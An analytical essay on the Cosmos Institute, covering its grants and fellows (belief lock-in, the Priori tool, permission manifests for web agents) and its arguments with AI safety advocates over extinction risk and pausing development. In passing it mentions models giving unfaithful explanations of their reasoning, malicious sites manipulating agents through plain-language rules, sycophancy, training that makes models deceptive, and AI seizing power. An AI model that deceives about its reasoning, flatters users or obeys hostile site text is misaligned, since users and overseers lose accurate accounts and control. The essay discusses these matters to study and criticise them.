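In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examine whether whole populations could get stuck in their beliefs. They model a group of people who all consult one AI. The AI learns from their opinions, but they treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own views twice. In the model, the group settles on a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in them and by their trust in the AI, is greater than one. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The trust required looks alarmingly low for an AI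 with millions of users, but Qiu, He and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

The researchers also simulated 100 people consulting an AI that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. Evidence from real users was less clear. In a year of conversations from a ChatGPT mirror site, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards when the site switched to new GPT versions. But over the full year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials.

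Cosmos supported only one of these two papers, *Martingale Score*, which also acknowledges three other funders. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges several funders but not Cosmos. The Cosmos money for *Martingale Score* probably came late in the project. Zhonghao He's CV (2025) lists his own Cosmos grant and describes the paper as already under review. NeurIPS took submissions in May 2025, the month Cosmos and FIRE opened the truth-seeking programme, and Cosmos announced Qiu's grant in August.

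As a fellow, Qiu is building tools that help AI models find and resolve contradictions in their own reasoning, so that the models can help users do the same. Consistency is a useful goal, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

### Priori

Every answer from a chatbot involves choices that the user never sees, such as what tone to take, what to emphasise and which values to assume. Priori lists these choices beside the answer as controls the user can adjust. Someone who asks for help with a letter to their landlord might discover that the draft puts keeping the peace ahead of getting the deposit back, and reverse that. (The example is invented, but it is the kind of choice the tool is meant to expose.)

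Priori fits Cosmos's idea of autonomy unusually well. It still gives people an answer, which many of them want, but makes that answer easier to disagree with. It may also suit people who don't know enough to ask a good follow-up question, because it shows them what they could have asked for.

It is hard to know whether the listed choices are the ones that shaped the answer, because language models can give tidy explanations that don't match what drove their output. Another Cosmos grantee, Giovanni Occhipinti, works on this problem. According to Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*, he used models' internal activity to train classifiers that could tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning with over 90% accuracy. A simpler check for Priori's controls is to move one and see whether the answer changes only in that respect. But a control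 could pass that test even if the list omitted a more important choice.

Steven is planning a study with Cathy Fang, an MIT Media Lab researcher and fellow grantee, on how Priori affects users' autonomy. They have not published any results yet. The study would be most informative if it compared Priori with an ordinary chatbot and measured more than whether people felt in control. The researchers could, for example, record what participants care about beforehand, give them answers that subtly conflict with those concerns, and count how often they notice. They would also need to check how many people still adjust the settings after a few weeks, since a tool meant to reduce deference does little for users who leave every setting at its default.

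### Rules for AI agents on the web

Marro's Institute for Decentralized AI is a Cosmos project, but the AI Safety Fund funds it, according to its recruitment post *Come to Oxford Stanford to work on decentralized AI security*. The institute offered five visiting places, four of them at Oxford, for stays of six to twelve months.

The case for the institute has two parts. First, a few companies control the most advanced AI, and spreading the data, computing power, governance and benefits more widely would make that control harder to abuse. Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse a system, so the security work has to come early. Second, AI agents with many different owners already interact on the internet, where nobody oversees them all.

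Marro's best-developed answer to the second problem is agent-permissions.json, a file that lists what AI agents may do on a website. A site that can't tell a helpful shopping agent from a hostile bot often blocks both. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish this file at a standard address, where agents can read it before they act.

Some rules are precise: they specify an action, the part of the page it applies to, whether agents may do it, and any conditions. A site could let agents click "Post" up to ten times an hour, or require a human to confirm before an agent follows a link. The agent's browser software can check these rules before every click and block anything forbidden. Other rules are in ordinary language, such as "don't send direct messages to users", and the agent's language model has to interpret them. The file can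 also point agents to an API, a structured connection that is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

The scheme is modeled on robots.txt, a file websites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and compliance is likewise voluntary. Major search engines generally respect robots.txt, but companies scraping data often ignore it. Marro and colleagues therefore expect their file to work best for sites that gain from an agent's visit, such as shops and booking services, and less well for sites that depend on advertising. They also warn that a malicious site could use the ordinary-language rules to manipulate an agent.

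The team has built a Python library for agents and a tool that writes the file for site owners. These show that the idea works technically, but the paper gives no adoption figures, and a standard has little value until many sites and agents use it. The standard fits Cosmos's decentralization pillar better than the kind of autonomy McCord usually talks about, because it protects website owners' control over their sites but does not strengthen visitors' judgment.

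Cosmos's share of the credit is again unclear. Cosmos Institute's *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025) listed the protocol in August, a month before Marro's institute launched. Six of the paper's fifteen authors give Marro's institute as an affiliation, but the acknowledgements list a British research council and Microsoft as the sources of Marro's own support.

### The grants as a route into the fellowship

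Qiu and Steven show how the grants can work as a cheap trial for the fellowship. Cosmos pays for ninety days of work, sees the result, and can then offer a longer award. The pool of grantees has grown quickly. In August 2025, Cosmos announced 27 truth-seeking projects and 14 others. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists another 20, and in 2026 Cosmos announced 80 at once: 40 on autonomy, 33 on truth-seeking and 7 from the Oxford seminar.

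Many of the 80 projects aim to measure things that Cosmos has so far mostly argued about. Andrea Álvarez Marín, in Costa Rica, is building an index of whether legislators who use AI keep their independent judgment. Farrell Gregory is testing whether AI gives more weight to people's stated values or their observed habits. Other projects are closer to products, such as Nayel Kaddar's Socratic AI for bringing patients' values into medical decisions. The oddest may be Natalie Hogg's "Looks Like Montaigne", a language model trained on self-questioning prose that deliberately reaches no conclusion.

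Earlier grants have led to publications, according to the institute. Brandon Duderstadt trained a language model on American English from 1990 to 2019 to predict a document's words and the year it was written, which lets it detect when words change meaning. The ACL conference accepted his paper for 2026, and the ICLR conference chose Occhipinti's work for an oral presentation the same year. Other grantees have started ventures, including the AI evaluation nonprofit Sophron Research and the learning app Wondering.

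Some results are hard to judge from the summaries. Rhea Karty's Replication Radar looks for signs that a scientific field rests on weak studies, such as rings of authors who cite each other. Cosmos reports that the tool flagged most of the papers involved in psychology's replication crisis using only data from before the crisis. Cosmos doesn't say how many sound papers the tool also flagged, and without that number a high detection rate means little.

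On Consider, a prototype Oxford platform, an AI takes the other side of a moral disagreement so that people can reflect on their views. When the team invited experts to try it, even they instinctively tried to win. This finding is useful, but it is a problem for any tool meant to make people more thoughtful by arguing with them.

### How strong is the record?

The claim about NeurIPS papers can only be partly checked. The conference's site lists *Martingale Score*, so at least one NeurIPS paper from 2025 had Cosmos support. But Cosmos announced Qiu as a grantee that year, and he appears as a fellow only later. Leech, who was a fellow in 2025, had a paper still under review at NeurIPS in 2026, and the accepted NeurIPS paper on his CV dates from 2020. The unnamed members of the cohort may well have published other NeurIPS papers.

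It is also easy to credit the institute with work its fellows had already done. Cosmos's profile of Qiu mentions ProgressGym, an open-source project for studying moral progress in AI, and his best-paper award at ACL 2025. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues presented *ProgressGym* at NeurIPS in 2024, before Qiu's Cosmos grant. Foresight Institute's page *Tianyi Alex Qiu* lists many of the same achievements, which is natural for a researcher with several backers but makes it hard to tell what any one of them contributed.

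Cosmos's small grants can make up a tiny share of a project's funding. One AI training infrastructure project reports on its Manifund page, *infinitezero network*, that it raised about $165,000, of which $5,000 (3%) came from Cosmos. A small early grant can still matter more than its size suggests if it gives a project more time or persuades other funders.

There is no known comparison between the people Cosmos funded and similar applicants it turned down. The publications and companies could therefore mostly reflect good selection, since someone who can win a place at a leading conference might have done so without Cosmos. Cosmos chose each of its first two truth-seeking cohorts from hundreds of applications, so it could follow the applicants who narrowly missed out and see what they went on to build.

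## Where does Cosmos stand on AI safety, and do its arguments hold?

Several Cosmos fellows work on making AI safe, yet the institute began by defining itself against much of the AI safety movement. McCord set out his position in a 2024 Cosmos Institute essay, *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, published before the launch. Existential pessimists, as he calls them, fear that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. McCord rejects both and offers a "third way", though he writes that Cosmos shares the accelerationists' optimism in key respects. He sees pessimism as the dominant school, with $883 million behind it over ten years, a figure he later revised upward to about $1.5 billion.

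### The case against the pessimists

McCord has separate complaints about rationalists, longtermists and effective altruists. The most detailed answer is a comment by a user called RobertM under Cosmos Institute's launch post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum.

Rationalists are a community that formed around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. McCord calls their idea of rationality myopic because it comes down to updating probabilities on new evidence and picking the action with the best expected outcome. He thinks Plato, Aristotle and Kant would not have recognised this as the whole of reason. RobertM replied that McCord never explained what a less myopic version would look like or named a mistake that the narrow version had caused. That reply seems fair, since people with a narrow theory of reason can still be right about a particular danger.

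McCord argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often overlook nearer harms such as isolation, propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs because they focus on extreme cases. RobertM pointed out that overlooking these harms wouldn't make their concern about extinction wrong. He added that the average longtermist working on AI risk has probably thought about them more than 99% of people have, but that is only his impression.

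McCord has a better objection to longtermism, which RobertM did not address. He says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom both predicts and recommends a single world authority made possible by AI. McCord fears that such an authority would look after people so completely that they would have nothing left to decide. He is objecting to the remedy, so he could be right even if Bostrom is right about the danger.

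McCord accuses effective altruists of putting arguments about what is worth pursuing "beyond rational inquiry". RobertM found this baffling, since having those arguments is most of what effective altruists do. McCord's criticism is stronger when he says that they try to measure family love, courage in war and religious devotion on one scale. But a commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog replied that limited resources force everyone to make such comparisons, and that effective altruists at least try to make them systematically.

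The sharpest dispute is about arithmetic. McCord says that when effective altruism meets AI, it produces this equation:

tiny probability of doom × negative infinity = negative infinity

The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that believing in God requires. Once the stakes are infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of doom counts for as much as a one-in-two chance, and almost any sacrifice to reduce it looks justified.

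RobertM answered that no serious researcher relies on this. He said he had never met anyone working on AI risk who put the chance of extinction below 1%, and that most put it between 5% and 99.5%. At those probabilities, the expected harm is large without assuming infinite stakes. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance to 80 million. RobertM's acquaintances are a skewed sample, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it. But the case for worrying depends on whether figures like 5% are reasonable, and McCord's essay doesn't examine them.

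RobertM's broader complaint was that McCord treats each side as roughly an emotional stance and ignores the reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. RobertM overstated this a little, since McCord does describe Bostrom's view that a highly intelligent system could have any goal, and that many goals would give it a reason to seize power. But McCord never says which step of this argument he rejects. He moves on to what this kind of fear does to people, which doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

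McCord partly explains Cosmos's wider focus by saying that human reason is too limited to foresee technology's long-term effects. RobertM replied that McCord is forecasting too, because he must believe his own path will have better consequences than the alternatives. Cosmos could answer that gradual reform requires less foresight, because people can try something, watch what happens and correct it. This works well for mistakes that people survive. It works for AI only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, and people who believe in extinction risk doubt that they will be.

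McCord does not seem to have replied to RobertM. He answered a friendlier comment in the LessWrong thread and came back to announce an essay contest, but had not responded to RobertM there by February 2026. Another commenter agreed with RobertM and asked McCord to say what was wrong with particular arguments by safety researchers. On the institute's own blog, a reader said McCord had failed an "ideological Turing test", meaning that he couldn't describe his opponents' views in terms they would accept. No reply from him appears there either.

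### The accelerationists and the third way

McCord's criticism of the accelerationists is more convincing. He says they can't agree on whether AI is a tool or humanity's successor. If it is a tool, somebody has to decide what it is for, because growth alone can't settle that. A successor would make people only a stage in a process where their interests don't count. He also argues that accelerationists have borrowed free markets from classical liberalism but dropped its morality. Locke and Montesquieu expected individual rights and limited government to guide progress.

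But McCord puts people in the wrong places on his line from fear to hope. He describes rationalists as wanting to transcend suffering and death, which is a hopeful aim. RobertM said he often heard rationalists praise capitalism. Many of them think AI could bring a marvellous future if developers solve the safety problem and a catastrophe if they don't. McCord's map has no obvious place for that view.

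In his third way, McCord wants people to use reason to judge between competing views of what technology is for. He prefers decentralized, gradual reform to redesigning society from above, and opposes any world-state set up in the name of safety. He also says Cosmos encourages constructive work on all perceived risks, including "species-level catastrophes".

In The New Atlantis, R. J. Snell criticized the idea of reason as an umpire. An umpire who understands only the physics of a moving ball can't referee a match, because he also has to know the purpose of the game. Similarly, Snell argued, reason can't tell us what to do with AI until we have a full account of what is good for human beings. He recommended Aristotle's tradition and warned that reading great books without any tradition may leave people relativists, since the books disagree.

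Cosmos has since partly answered Snell by making autonomy the centre of its work. He would probably still find this inadequate, because people who are free to choose still need to know what to choose. But he admits that Aristotle won't persuade everyone, so under his proposal people of different traditions would still have to work out how to govern AI together. His proposal wouldn't satisfy RobertM at all, because we couldn't use even a complete theory of the good life to work out how likely AI is to kill us. Snell also repeats McCord's mistake of presenting the infinity equation as what effective altruists believe.

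### What Cosmos could have said instead

Cosmos could give a better reply without disputing the risk of extinction. Even if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, there is a 90% chance that people will live with it, and it matters whether they can still think for themselves. Someone can believe this and also want more safety research.

In McCord and Green's podcast, McCord came close to this position. He complained about how little money goes to human flourishing, but said he understood the need to think carefully about existential risk if the stakes were high. Even at $10,000 each, Cosmos's grants would total only a thousandth of the money he says is behind the pessimists. Other funders also support work on flourishing, so the true gap is smaller, but an extra dollar might well do more good if spent on flourishing. Effective altruists use similar reasoning when they look for important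 problems that others neglect.

The reply justifies spending money on autonomy, but it isn't a reason to oppose a pause. If the chance of extinction is high, slowing down could be worth a great deal, including to people who care about autonomy. To argue against a pause, Cosmos has to address how large the risk is or show that pausing wouldn't reduce it.

### How the position has changed

McCord's early tone was combative. In *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, an undated paper written after the launch, he groups development pauses with bombing data centres as things pessimists advocate, and compares both camps' reductionism to Soviet Marxism. According to the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Ep 105*, McCord, who was his guest, added regulators and "techno-authoritarians" to the groups that fall short. His policy suggestions are milder. According to his author page at the magazine *Reason*, he called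 for transparency, competition and open debate in an article there.

By 2026 McCord was more worried about people who want to help than about doomsayers, who hardly come up in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. There he criticises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of a "Choice Engine", an AI that steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. McCord argues that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias, so it ends up setting the standard by which people judge their own lives.

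A week later, Harry Law wrote directly about extinction in Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. He criticizes P(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky puts it at 95 to 100%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at zero. The average among surveyed AI researchers is about 14%. Law says that nothing can correct these numbers. A good forecaster earns trust through hundreds of predictions that others can check, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions. The estimate also changes depending on whether we treat the event as a technology going wrong or as the arrival of a new kind of intelligence.

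Law is much fairer to safety researchers than McCord was. He says that AI risk deserves attention, and he praises researchers for making claims that experiments can refute, such as the claim that training a model in a certain way will make it deceptive. He also notes that rationalists themselves distrust arguments from tiny probabilities, which they call "Pascal's mugging".

As an alternative to P(doom), Law recommends that institutions fund a range of approaches, set thresholds for observable harm and start with cheap, reversible measures. This is incomplete, because a funder dividing money between AI safety and pandemics still has to decide how much each deserves, which implies a view of the odds even if nobody writes it down. Law's standard would also be a problem for Cosmos's own fear that AI will erode human judgment. Experiments can test whether students learn less with a chatbot, but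 there is no record of civilisations losing their capacity for judgment to AI. Parts of this fear and of the fear of AI doom can be tested, but nobody can yet test the larger conclusion of either.

Jack Clark departed most clearly from the launch post when he gave the Cosmos lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI had advertised a talk about mental autonomy as the greatest challenge ahead. Clark did discuss how AI had given him more scope to pursue his own interests, but he also said there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills every person on the planet, according to the text in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He thought an AI able to build its own successor might arrive within two years, which would leave little time for the gradual correction that McCord favours. He said it would probably be good to slow development "elegantly" if that were possible, but he saw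 no coordinated global slowdown and described companies and countries racing each other.

McCord didn't take up the slowdown in the conversation that followed, judging by the lightly edited transcript on Cosmos Institute's blog. He asked about Clark's earlier remark that people who take AI safety seriously become more willing to argue for drastic and dystopian measures, even physical force. Clark said he had learned how hard it is for any single decisive act to change a complex world, and now preferred many overlapping safety measures. That brought him closer on method to McCord, who has long favoured distributed solutions, but Clark still disagreed with the launch post about whether slowing down would be wise.

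### Can an open society pause AI?

The launch post says that a pause is "not only impossible in an open society but also unwise." Taken literally, "impossible" is too strong. A company in an open society is free to stop training its own models, and getting it to stop doesn't require a police state.

But people who call for a pause usually want all the leading developers to stop or slow down for months or years. If only one company stopped, its rivals would have no obligation to do the same.

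Clark described the difficulty in an NPR interview that September, reported in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). To illustrate, suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each lab does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and gain 1 each instead of 3.

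Two changes could get both labs to slow down. First, a government could fine any lab that races. With a fine of 2, a lab would get 2 from racing and 3 from slowing down if the other lab slowed down, or −1 from racing and 0 from slowing down if the other lab raced, so both would slow down. Second, the labs could become afraid of winning. If racing alone were worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own system, each lab would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. This would require trust and some way to check that the other lab had slowed down, but not necessarily a powerful state.

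Some people in the industry now seem to want something like a pause. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until the labs agree on shared safety standards and wants governments to coordinate internationally. Anthropic called for a global pause in June, according to TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026). But President Trump opposes a slowdown and wants to beat China, according to *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (Tangermann, 2026). His opposition makes a long pause unlikely for now, but voters in an open society can change their government's position. Many democracies ban human reproductive cloning and remain open societies, although they gave up far less money than they would by pausing AI.

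To argue that a pause would be unwise, McCord writes, "Imagine if we had paused before Darwin or Einstein." The comparison is poor, because a halt to training the largest AI models would leave scientists free to think and publish, and the theory of evolution can't act on its own, as an AI might. He could make a stronger case by arguing that delay would harm sick people, since AI might speed up medical research.

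Supporters of a slowdown think the delay is worth it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a slowdown would give society more time to prepare. He and his co-authors propose a transition to superintelligence that takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Someone who believes in learning by trial and error, as McCord does, has good reason to want those extra years. A short halt is easy to reverse, so it would also fit part of Law's advice.

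Cosmos's worry about freedom is more serious. In its launch post, Cosmos says that governance inspired by fears about safety can subtly erode people's freedom of action, though it gives no example. A global slowdown would need inspectors who could find out who is training what, and a government could abuse that power. But rules for a handful of companies would barely affect most people's freedom, and an unrestrained race could leave those companies with enormous power. Concentrated power is one of the safety problems that the plan Axios described is meant to solve. Cosmos would need to compare the danger from safety governance with the danger from an unrestrained race, and so far it has said much more about the first.

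### Shared people, shared problems

Cosmos and the safety field draw on some of the same people, including Qiu and Leech. Ben Bariach, whom Cosmos made a Senior Research Fellow, is senior director of frontier safety and alignment at Microsoft Superintelligence.

Cosmos and AI safety researchers also study many of the same faults. Safety researchers treat sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a failure of training, while Cosmos sees it as a threat to truth-seeking. Both want models to be honest about their reasoning, and both worry about AI helping someone seize power, the subject of Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval. In *Brave New Nudge*, McCord argues that people who are used to deferring to a good system are badly placed to notice when a system starts to exploit them. If that is right, weaker human judgment would make it harder to keep control of AI, and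 the two groups should want to fund some of the same work.

They still disagree about what to prioritize and who should decide how fast AI develops. A researcher who expects extinction within a few years will see better chatbot habits as a minor issue, and may accept much stronger government powers than McCord would.

Cosmos's ties to the AI companies give it access to people who can change how models behave. Those ties could also make Cosmos slower to criticise those companies, though the evidence so far is mixed. McCord named his warning about dependence after Anthropic's product and raised it with Clark in public. Clark is also keener on slowing down than Cosmos was in its launch post, so company influence can't easily explain why Cosmos opposes a pause. But companies are more comfortable with a focus on how people use AI than with the question of whether they should be building the next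 model.

At Oxford, McCord asked Clark whether Claude makes people better thinkers when they aren't using it. Clark described a version of Claude that had interviewed 80,000 people about their hopes and fears, and said Anthropic hadn't measured the effect on them. McCord moved on to his next topic. Few outsiders are better placed to ask Anthropic to study that effect, and the results would matter to Cosmos's whole case.
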